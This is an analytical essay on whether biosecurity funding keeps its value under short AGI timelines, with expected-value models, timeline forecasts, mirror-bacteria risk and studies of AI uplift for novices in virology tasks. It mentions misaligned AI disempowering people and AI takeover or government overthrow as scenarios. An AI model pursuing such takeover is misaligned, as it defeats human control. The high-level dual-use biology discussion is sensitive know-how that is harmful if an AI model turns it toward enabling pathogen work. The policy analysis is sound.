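# Is biosecurity work still worth funding if artificial general intelligence arrives soon?

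## The argument that AGI makes biosecurity work obsolete

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Before anyone falls ill, companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and regulators restrict the riskiest experiments. Biodefence is the part of biosecurity that protects people once a pathogen is spreading, with masks, clean indoor air, detection, vaccines and drugs.

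Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some forecasters now expect it within a few years, and soon after it superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every field. An AI is aligned if it pursues the aims its makers and users intend, and misaligned if it does not.

A donor deciding where to give, or a biologist planning a career, may have to choose between biosecurity and work on AI itself, such as alignment research or AI policy. Both attract people who want to lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Someone who expects AGI soon may favor AI work, because many biosecurity projects take years to protect anyone, and by then AI may have removed the problem or replaced it with a worse one.

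### The argument in steps

The claim that AGI makes biosecurity a poor investment has no canonical statement. Its parts lie scattered over posts, comment threads and interviews, mostly by people in or near effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Assembled, they make this argument:

1. AGI will arrive soon.
2. If it is aligned, it will end biological threats.
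3. If it is misaligned, it will kill or disempower people whatever biodefences they have.
4. So biosecurity work counts only until AGI arrives.
5. Little biological risk falls in that time.
6. So AI work is the better use of money and careers.

Step 2 is a case of deferral, which means leaving a problem for more capable future AI to solve instead of working on it now. AI companies reason similarly about their own risks. In an interview with Wiblin, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says that essentially every frontier company has the same safety plan for superintelligence. Once AI starts to automate AI research, the company would shift much of that AI labour from further acceleration to protection.

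Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 only if AGI settles the matter one way or the other and does so immediately, and both assumptions are questionable. Even people who favour the argument accept that a superintelligence might not share human aims and yet do no harm, and such a system might leave the risk from pathogens unchanged. The argument also leaves out the years in which AI can help attackers but has not yet made people safe from biological attack. This period could begin before AGI and continue after it arrives, and some people expect AI to worsen biological risk before lowering it.

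The argument also has a gap at step 6. Steps 1 to 5 are all about biosecurity, and they could all be true even if AI work achieved nothing. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that the next dollar would do more good in AI than in biosecurity. This is a claim about marginal value, the good done by the next person or dollar rather than the average one.

### What the argument would prove

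People treat three different conclusions as one: that biosecurity work has no value, that it is less valuable than it used to be, and that it is less valuable than AI work. A donor could accept either of the last two without accepting the other.

AGI could reduce the value of a biosecurity project without making it worthless or less valuable than AI work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project would do 100 units of good in a world without AGI, and that there is an even chance AGI makes it redundant before it protects anyone. Its expected value drops to 50 units. A donor should still fund it if the same money would do 30 units of good in AI work, but should choose the AI work if it would do 200. Now suppose that AI also doubles the biological danger in the meantime, and so doubles the good the project would do if AGI didn't make it redundant. Its expected value returns to 100 units,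 but an AI project worth 200 would still be the better choice.

Concluding that a biosecurity project is worthless requires much stronger premises. Either AGI would have to be nearly certain to arrive before the project could help, or the risk before then would have to be close to zero. Steps 2 and 3 would also have to hold almost without exception. If there is real doubt about these requirements, the project still has some value.

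In practice, people still reason this way. *Enough about AI timelines*, a forum post from April 2025, describes people who abandon projects that might work but would not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. They act as though work finished after a forecast's median date for AGI "won't count", even though the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

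### Who holds which version

The strong form of this argument comes from longtermists, who believe that most moral value lies in the far future, and it has circulated for some years on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The claim is that most longtermists, including most of those trained in biology, should work on AI rather than biosecurity. The most confident version puts the share at about 95%. Part of the reasoning is that AGI could bring enormous growth in whatever people value, so AI work could help achieve that growth as well as prevent a disaster, while biosecurity work mainly prevents disaster.

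To assess the danger, advocates of the strong form start from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at about three times the risk from pandemics. They think his pandemic estimate is much too high. A pathogen would have to reach almost everyone to cause extinction, and they argue that about a thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover. They also expect most of any remaining extinction risk from pandemics to come in the second half of the century, after AGI. These arguments support step 5 only as it applies to extinction.

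The argument depends heavily on this restriction, under which a pandemic that killed 99% of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would hardly count. Critics reply that such a collapse could change whether, when and how anyone builds AGI, and that a recovered civilisation might never achieve what ours could have. Donors who give to protect people alive today have no reason to accept the restriction. The dispute is also hard to settle in public, because advocates of the argument ask for a concrete account, with probabilities, of how a pathogen could end humanity, and critics answer that a specific scenario would be dangerous information.

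The milder form of the argument says only that an early AGI lowers the value of slow projects. Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, argued that better forecasts of when AGI will arrive, though important, would help less than people assumed. A commenter added that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away.

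To express that remark as a formula, let *V* be the value of a project in a world without AGI, *L* its lead time (the time from its start until its protection is in place) and *T* the time until AGI. If the project is worth nothing once AGI exists, its expected value is *V* × P(*T* > *L*). With a median of 20 years, P(*T* > 20) is one half, so P(*T* > 30) must be smaller. The same thread mentions protective equipment, sequencing and medical countermeasures as expensive projects that funders were already weighing against AI work.

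*Consequences of AI timelines*, a topic page on the forum, gives the general rule that timelines affect how heavily to discount interventions with a delayed effect. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models this with a donor who divides money between fast and slow interventions. The best fast ones do five times as much good as the best slow ones in the first year, but a quarter as much in the long run. When the median date for AGI moves from 2040 to 2030, and the date of 75% probability from 2061 to 2040, the best plan is to spend more on fast interventions. Shorter timelines therefore count against slow projects rather than against biosecurity as such, which has both fast and slow ones.

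In an early forum post, JanB told people in biosecurity to plan for the possibility that AI might make research and engineering much easier and faster, probably within decades and maybe within a few years. The post drew no conclusion about careers. One reader replied that AI usually changes a field less over five to ten years than its proponents say, citing self-driving cars, and another expected the main gain to be quicker grant applications and other paperwork. A third pointed out that predictions of slow progress in AI capabilities had fared badly for a decade. The paperwork forecast has already proved wrong in mathematics, at least, where AI systems now solve problems that had defeated specialists for decades.

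### How soon is "soon"?

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Ord, says that before ChatGPT, "short" AGI timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years and "long" ones meant no sign of AGI in the next 30. "Short" now means within about five years, and many of the staunch sceptics say 10 or 20, which used to count as short.

Forecasts from November 2026 still differ a good deal. Earlier that year, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasons from mathematics, where AI does best on well-defined problems with checkable answers. Solving these is only part of a mathematician's job, because mathematicians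 also care about new concepts. AI companies mostly want methods that measurably work, so the same skill should cover more of their research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, make still bolder forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think that an AI able to replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The biggest influence on their update was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance,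 on the current trajectory, of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They disagree about whether AI can keep improving AI by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips, and Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that it can. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still much earlier than the "another 3 decades" to AGI in the title of Erdil's 2025 appearance with Tamay Besiroglu on Patel's podcast. Ord's median for transformative AI is similar,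 at 2038, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord would not rule out its arrival within nine months.

A project with a two-year lead time has about an 80% chance of being ready before an explosion of that kind if Erdil's figure is right, but less than a 50% chance if Kokotajlo's is.

Much of the argument about when AGI will arrive relies on one measurement, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts. In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Another year at that rate would increase the horizon tenfold, to roughly seven working weeks.

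*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

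A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons doubled as fast as the extrapolated ones, they would lag by about a year and a half, but Naam finds that OpenAI's have grown more slowly, so the lag would be longer. METR's own results also suggest a weakness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

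Step 2 needs an AI that can end biological threats, but most of the evidence behind the 2027 forecasts concerns an AI that can do AI research. That AI may arrive well before the one Step 2 needs. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that it shows superintelligence to be near. Sceptics think that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything may depend on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, including biology.

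Donors don't have to plan around a single arrival date for AGI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good a given strategy would do in it, and questions the common view that very short timelines deserve extra weight. A donor who thinks AGI is quite likely to arrive in 2028 can still have good reason to fund work that won't produce benefits until 2032.

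### Where each step could fail

Step 1 covers a range of possible dates for AGI, so its implications for a given project depend on whether the defence can be ready in time. Step 2 depends on whether, and how quickly, an aligned AGI would end biological threats. Step 3 fails if masks, clean air or shelters would help against a hostile AI. Step 4 depends on how to value a defence that AI may later make unnecessary, and step 5 on how much biological risk to expect before AGI. Step 6 requires comparing what the next dollar or worker would achieve in each field. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a biosecurity grantmaker, and Cotra both take AGI seriously and still make a case for biosecurity.

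## How to value a defence that AI may later make unnecessary

A defence against pandemics protects people from the day it is ready until the day they stop needing it. The formula *V* × P(*T* > *L*) leaves out the length of that period, so a project gets its full value even if it is ready only a day before AGI. A mask stockpile that is ready ten years before AGI does far more good than one ready a month before, because it covers more of the dangerous period.

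### Adding up the risk

Let *r* be the risk of a biological catastrophe in a given year, and *e* the effectiveness of the defence, meaning the share of that risk it removes. *L* is still the lead time. *T* is now the time until people no longer need the defence, which to begin with can be the same as the time until AGI. Then:

risk averted = *e* × (the sum of *r* over the years from *L* to *T*)

If the yearly risk is constant, this simplifies to *e* × *r* × (*T* − *L*), or zero if *T* comes before *L*. A donor can define "catastrophe" as extinction or as any pandemic above a chosen death toll, as long as *e* and *r* use the same definition. Adding up yearly risks slightly overstates the total, but the error hardly matters when the risks are small. For example, a yearly risk of 0.1% over twenty years gives a 1.98% chance of at least one catastrophe, rather than 2%.

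The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They describe a programme that halves the risk once it is ready.

| Years until AGI | Yearly risk | Lead time | Years of protection | Risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2 years | 18 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2 years | 3 | 0.15 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2 years | 3 | 0.75 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4 years | 1 | 0.25 percentage points |

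The programme's value depends on the yearly risk and the programme's lead time as much as on the AGI date. Bringing AGI forward from 20 years to 5 reduces that value by five sixths. If AI also raises the yearly risk fivefold, the programme regains most of the lost value. If the programme then takes two years longer, its value falls by two thirds. Two donors who agree that AGI is five years away can still value the same programme differently by a factor of five because they disagree about the yearly risk.

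Speed also matters more when timelines are short. If AGI is 20 years away, finishing the two-year programme a year early extends its protection from 18 years to 19, a gain of less than 6%. If AGI is five years away, it extends the protection from three years to four, a gain of a third. Before giving up on a biosecurity project, someone who expects AGI soon should ask whether money could speed it up.

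The yearly risk may vary, and a slow project loses less value if most of the risk comes late. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.7% and then 1.1%. The total is the same as for five years at 0.5%, but the two-year programme now averts 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.75, and the four-year programme averts 0.55 instead of 0.25. If the same risks came in reverse order, the four-year programme would avert only 0.05 percentage points.

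The yearly risk may rise as the period gets shorter. The forum post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* assumes that, without AI, humanity would probably learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within the next hundred years. If AI compresses a hundred years of progress into a decade, humanity would probably have that knowledge by 2036, even if no AI helps make the pathogen. The post allows that AI scientists might be safer than human ones per unit of research, but science at that speed would still be more dangerous per year.

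If the danger depends on scientific progress rather than on time, a shorter period may carry just as much risk. In the example, if 20 years of risk occurred within 5, the total would still be 2%, but the annual risk would be 0.4%. The two-year programme would then avert 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.9, only because the defence would be missing for two years out of five rather than two out of twenty. If AI also cut the time needed to build the defence to six months, the programme would again avert 0.9 points.

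Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the full calculation weights each year's risk by the probability that people will still need the defence that year. For example, a programme might take ten years to complete and then halve a yearly risk of 0.1%. A donor who assumes that AGI will arrive in exactly five years would see no value in it. But if there is an even chance that AGI takes 20 years instead, the programme reduces total risk by 0.25 percentage points in expectation. Ord reasons similarly in *Broad Timelines* that a book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late still has 80% of its expected value.

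### If the danger outlasts AGI

So far the defence has lost all its value on the day AGI arrives. That is too strict, because AGI may end the threat only gradually, or not at all. Let *p* be the probability that people still need the defence after AGI. The formula then has two parts:

risk averted = *e* × (the sum of *r* before AGI + *p* × the sum of *r* after AGI)

The sum before AGI still starts only when the defence is ready, as does the sum after AGI if the project finishes late. To illustrate, suppose that AGI arrives in five years and that the yearly risk until then is 0.5%. If the threat survives AGI, the risk is 0.1% a year until year 20. A defence that halves the risk would avert these amounts, in percentage points:

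| Lead time | *p* = 0 | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.825 | 1.125 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.625 |
| 6 years | 0 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Whether the two-year project is worth funding barely depends on whether *p* is zero or 10%. The six-year project provides no protection before AGI arrives, so all its value depends on *p*. If there is an even chance that people still need it, it averts more risk than the four-year project does when AGI ends the threat at once. A donor who expects AGI soon therefore needs a view about what it would do to biological threats before funding a slow project, but can largely do without one when funding a fast project.

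### Leaving the work to later AI

People who favour deferral are in effect arguing that *p* is low. *Which questions can't we punt?* (Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob, 2026) makes a careful version of their case about research on AI strategy, or how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. It argues that there are more open questions than researchers can study, and that AI will at some point vastly increase the capacity for such research. Work done today on a question that matters only after that point could be orders of magnitude less valuable, so researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before then.

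For concreteness, the authors put the end of this early period a month or two after research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. They guess that this will take about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. They advise leaving questions that belong to a later stage until then, unless there is a positive reason to start now. Even for questions that seem able to wait, they recommend a low-effort first attempt at an answer, in case that judgment is wrong.

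Much of the work they would postpone is on AI itself, including some research on aligning superintelligent systems and on preventing coups that only very strong AI would make possible. A donor who discounts biosecurity work because later AI could do it has to apply the same test to AI projects. They are undecided on biosecurity because they don't know whether AI-driven biological risks will become severe in the early period, or whether work on defences against later risks needs to start early.

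Ord worked out the size of the discount in a comment on the post. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a topic as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing appreciable. Today's contribution keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so Ord concludes that its value falls by about half on average. If the chance that AI does the work is 90%, the contribution keeps about a tenth of its value. AI might add nothing appreciable because the company where progress is fastest doesn't do that kind of work, because AI improves more slowly at the skills required, or because people need the results earlier than they expected.

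A project can still be worth funding after a discount, and Ord notes that it is not rare for the best project on one topic to be more than twice as good as the best on another. Ord also asks how a whole field should divide its effort, using the common assumption that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same amount of good. The marginal value of work is then proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total so far. If *q* is the chance that later AI does the work, the discounted marginal value is roughly proportional to (1 − *q*)/*x*. The best division of effort makes this equal across topics, so *x* should be proportional to 1 − *q*. A topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth.

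If biosecurity work has an even chance of becoming redundant, AI work has none, and the two fields are otherwise equal, the calculation gives biosecurity a third of the total. The most confident advocates of the argument against biosecurity want about 95% of longtermists to work on AI. To justify that split by redundancy alone, they would need a probability of about 95% that later AI makes biosecurity work redundant, though they also have other reasons for favouring AI. The total includes what other people have already done, so if a field already has more than its share, the calculation gives no reason to add to it.

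Ord notes that his result may depend partly on assuming that AI help is either overwhelming or absent. A more specific problem for biodefence is that the calculation treats today's work as useless if AI later does the same work, even though a defence that is ready early protects people in the meantime. Ord's 1 − *q* is the same quantity as *p*, and it multiplies only the risk after AGI. In the table's example, a 90% chance that AI takes over the work cuts the value of the six-year project tenfold, from 0.7 percentage points to 0.07. The two-year project falls only from 1.5 to 0.825, because half its value comes before AGI.

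Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the post's three authors, accepted Ord's mathematics but questioned whether a discount was the right approach. Someone who works on a topic in case AI help fails to arrive should plan explicitly for the worlds where that happens and ask how much influence people today have over them. Cotton-Barratt expects such worlds to go significantly worse than ones with timely AI help, but doesn't know which are easier to influence. People might also be able to make the AI help more likely to arrive.

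The threat might survive AGI because the transition went badly, and the yearly risk could then stay at 0.5% instead of dropping back to 0.1% as the example assumed. At *p* = 10%, the two-year project would then avert 0.375 percentage points of risk after AGI instead of 0.075. Planning for worlds where the transition goes badly also affects what to build. For example, a stockpile for a world without AI help must be one that people can distribute and use on their own. Ord agreed that conditioning on such worlds is technically correct, and said that it is fairly easy within a project but harder when choosing between projects.

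Ord and Cotton-Barratt also disagree about how high *q* can go, which matters because moving from 90% to 95% almost halves the value that remains. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do a great deal of work on a key issue before the issue becomes critical. Outsiders may not have access to the best systems, ideas may need time to spread, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt thinks confidence above 90% is often justified, because if AI brings enormous progress in many fields, some hard tasks will become very easy and someone will probably do them. Cotton-Barratt's analogy is that people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

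Cotton-Barratt's confidence is about thinking, though, and defences are physical. In another comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut argued that strategy is almost purely cognitive work, while other kinds of preparation need other inputs and may involve unavoidable delays. He thought leaving them for later was risky, especially if events then move fast, and gave biological monitoring and defences as an example. He gave no figures for the delays, but his point fits the formula well, because an AGI that sets out to end biological threats also has a lead time.

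If AGI arrives in year 5 but protection takes two more years to manufacture and distribute, people need the older defence until year 7. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the two-year project then averts 1.25 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.75 if there were no delay. The four-year project averts 0.75 instead of 0.25. A sufficiently capable AI might shorten the delay, but it would have to speed up manufacturing and installation in buildings as well as design.

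Some biosecurity work is mostly thinking, such as comparing policies or drafting response plans, and much of it could wait for better AI if nobody needs the results soon. Another commenter on the post argued for doing a little of it anyway, because people who have done a kind of work know what good work looks like. That makes them better at automating it, just as it makes them better at hiring for it.

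### Which timelines to plan for

A donor who is unsure when AGI will arrive might still favour projects suited to early arrival if money or effort would achieve more in that case. In its January 2026 note, Forethought compares how much money or effort would achieve, which it calls "leverage", if AI research and development were fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The usual argument for giving extra weight to the scenario where automation comes in 2027 is that fewer people are preparing for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated that this future would be worth 29% and 54% more, respectively, if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. It would be worth less if automation came in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments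 would probably have more influence by then. So focusing on 2027 makes sense only if a person could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that scenario than in 2035.

Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the field may well meet that condition, because they can start at once. Funders probably don't, because it takes time to turn money into organisations and trained staff, and two years may be too short to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully. Forethought therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent a takeover should focus on scenarios nearer 2035. Forethought presents this as a rough note, and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the shortest timeline look best.

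Biosecurity mostly belongs in the note's other category, work that improves the future only if AI does not take over. The note tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of ten years or more for this work, because a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. A longtermist can account for this in the formula by multiplying the risk averted by the probability of avoiding a takeover. If that probability were, say, 60%, the two-year project's 0.75 percentage points would count as 0.45. Someone who cares about people alive today would discount less, since protection before a takeover still saves them from a pandemic.

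The two contributors also estimated the chance, over roughly the next century, of a catastrophe other than a takeover or an extreme concentration of power, chiefly from war or bioweapons. Mia put it at 3% if automation comes in 2027, 4% if in 2035 and 5% if in 2045. Will put it at 1.5%, 3% and 4.5%. The wait for automation is about ten times as long in the 2045 scenario as in the 2027 one, but the risk rises by only two thirds in Mia's estimates and triples in Will's. Longer timelines give more people access to dangerous biological capabilities for more years, but they also give governments more time to put safeguards in place. Mia describes the numbers as guesses. They also can't be used as values of *r*, because they include war and cover decades after automation.

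One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still focus on short timelines, putting the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter reasoned that short timelines are easier to plan for, because less will have changed, and that they are riskier, which leaves more scope for reducing risk. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at long timelines is if AGI comes early. The commenter was very uncertain whether work to improve the future beyond mere survival is an exception, since it might have more leverage on long timelines.

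To check the claim about transfer against the formula, we can compare the two-year programme, which halves the risk, with a hypothetical eight-year programme that cuts it by 80%. If AGI is 20 years away and the yearly risk is 0.1%, the fast programme averts 0.9 percentage points of risk and the slow one averts 0.96. If AGI is five years away and the yearly risk is 0.5%, the fast programme averts 0.75 points and the slow one averts none. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the fast programme is better, averting an average of 0.825 points compared with 0.48. Even a perfect defence would average only 0.6 points if it took eight years.

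This advantage depends on the fast defence lasting. Masks and drugs expire, and a stockpile that lasted ten years and was never renewed would avert only 0.5 percentage points in the 20-year case instead of 0.9. Slow projects also lose value if they wait for the AGI date to become clearer. If a donor delays the eight-year programme for five years to see whether AGI arrives, it is ready in year 13 and averts 0.56 points instead of 0.96. Forethought also argues more generally that people cannot always postpone work for long timelines without loss.

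### Keeping hazardous information secret

A shorter period before AGI doesn't always reduce how much risk a measure averts. Withholding hazardous information is one example. Researchers sometimes learn things that could help someone cause a pandemic, which is why some critics decline to describe how a pathogen could end humanity. Silence usually only delays the spread of such knowledge, because someone else will probably make the same discovery later.

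Suppose that publishing a finding would add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk, and that if its discoverer keeps quiet, others will publish it in five years. Silence then averts 0.1 percentage points of risk whether AGI ends the threat in 20 years or in five, because it works immediately and all five years of delay count in both cases. If AGI is 20 years away, that is only a quarter of the added risk, since the information is public for the last 15 years, but if AGI is five years away, it is all of it. "Someone will publish it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse for publishing when AGI is near.

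Publication can also help defenders, but they need time to use the finding, so whether to publish can depend on how soon AGI arrives. Suppose defenders would need four years to turn the finding into a countermeasure, which would then reduce risk by 0.03 percentage points a year. If AGI is 20 years away, publishing now brings the countermeasure forward by five years and averts 0.15 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.1 that publication adds. If AGI is five years away, the countermeasure protects people for only one year before AGI arrives and averts 0.03 points, so withholding the finding is better.

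AI may also help others make the discovery sooner, so that secrecy delays them less. If they needed only one year, secrecy would avert 0.02 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1. But AI might also help more people act on what they learn. If that raised the added risk fivefold, to 0.1% a year, one year of secrecy would avert as much risk as the original five.

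## How much biological risk to expect before AGI

The formula in the last section uses *r*, the yearly risk, which depends on which catastrophe a donor wants to prevent. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 could easily happen again within 25 years even if nobody misuses biology. A pandemic that threatened human survival is much less likely, and since one has never happened, estimates of its likelihood rest on judgment.

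### The risk without AI

The Center for Global Development (2023), a think tank, simulated epidemics of naturally occurring respiratory pathogens and of viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola. It estimated that an epidemic with COVID-19's death toll has a 2–3% chance in any given year, or roughly an even chance over 25 years. It put the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people at 4.2%. These estimates are lower bounds, because the simulations leave out other pathogens, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

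At 2–3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic before AGI is 33–46% if AGI is 20 years away, and still 10–14% if it is five years away. Step 5 of the argument against biosecurity, that little biological risk comes before AGI, is therefore hard to defend if a donor's goal is to prevent another COVID-19, but easier if the goal is to prevent extinction.

Deliberate attacks are harder to count. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists on biological weapons, in breach of the treaty that bans them, and very likely produced smallpox in large quantities. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have active programmes today. A state that released a contagious weapon would risk infecting its own people, which the biosecurity grantmaker Snyder-Beattie considers a strong reason to expect restraint. But the Soviet programme still invested heavily in smallpox,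 partly because such programmes develop their own bureaucratic interests.

Terrorists have seldom pursued biological weapons. The best-known groups that did, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, mostly chose agents that do not spread between people and made basic mistakes. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that today's AI could help people avoid some of those mistakes.

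In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie estimated a 1–3% chance that a biological catastrophe will threaten human survival within our lifetimes. Spread evenly over 50 years, that is 0.02–0.06% a year. The risk probably varies over time, since the technology is improving.

### Mirror bacteria

Longtermists who favour AI work doubt that any pathogen could reach enough people to cause extinction, and professional forecasters have also tended to rank that risk low. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters, about half of them subject experts, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Both the experts and the generalists thought engineered pathogens were the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

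Mirror bacteria, once little known, are now the main candidate for a biological threat that could cause human extinction. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, although researchers at some laboratories had considered it an exciting project.

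Immune systems have evolved to recognise invaders largely by the usual shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow inside a person almost undetected. It might do the same in many animals and perhaps in plants, which could let it persist in soil and vegetation without passing between people. Remote communities would be safe from an ordinary pandemic that burned out before reaching them, but their survival is less certain here because they could catch a mirror bacterium from their surroundings. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to a whole world living without an immune system. Antibiotics would not be enough, because the entire US production, including what farms use, could treat only about 10% of the country's population and could not treat forests or crops.

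Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release of mirror bacteria would be catastrophic at between 10% and 80%. One reason for doubt is that a mirror bacterium might compete poorly outside a host. It could use fewer kinds of food, and it could not swap genes with other bacteria, so it would adapt more slowly. Snyder-Beattie expects it to survive in small amounts in many places rather than take over whole ecosystems. No one knows how fast it would spread. Some bacteria that infect only plants take more than a year to cross an orchard, but insects and travellers could carry a mirror bacterium much further.

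The 10–80% range applies only if someone builds and releases a mirror bacterium, and most estimates put the first one at least ten years away. Moulange reports that the geneticist George Church fears AI could shorten that to less than ten years. For a donor who expects AGI in five years, mirror bacteria add little to *r* before AGI unless AI greatly speeds up the relevant science. If it does, the danger and AGI would arrive closer together, as in the last section's example of 20 years' risk squeezed into five.

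### AI and beginners: two experiments

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than without it. The largest laboratory test of uplift so far took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and participants received a goal for each task but no instructions.

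The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. On the main measure, completing all three central tasks, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance easily explains this difference (P = 0.759).

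The secondary results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The AI group also finished cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

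The researchers also pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. The estimate is imprecise because so few people completed the tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift for beginners from those models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

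The participants' records suggest that the help was limited because models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners at a computer instead. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several AI models. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the group with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that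 figure is a ratio of odds.

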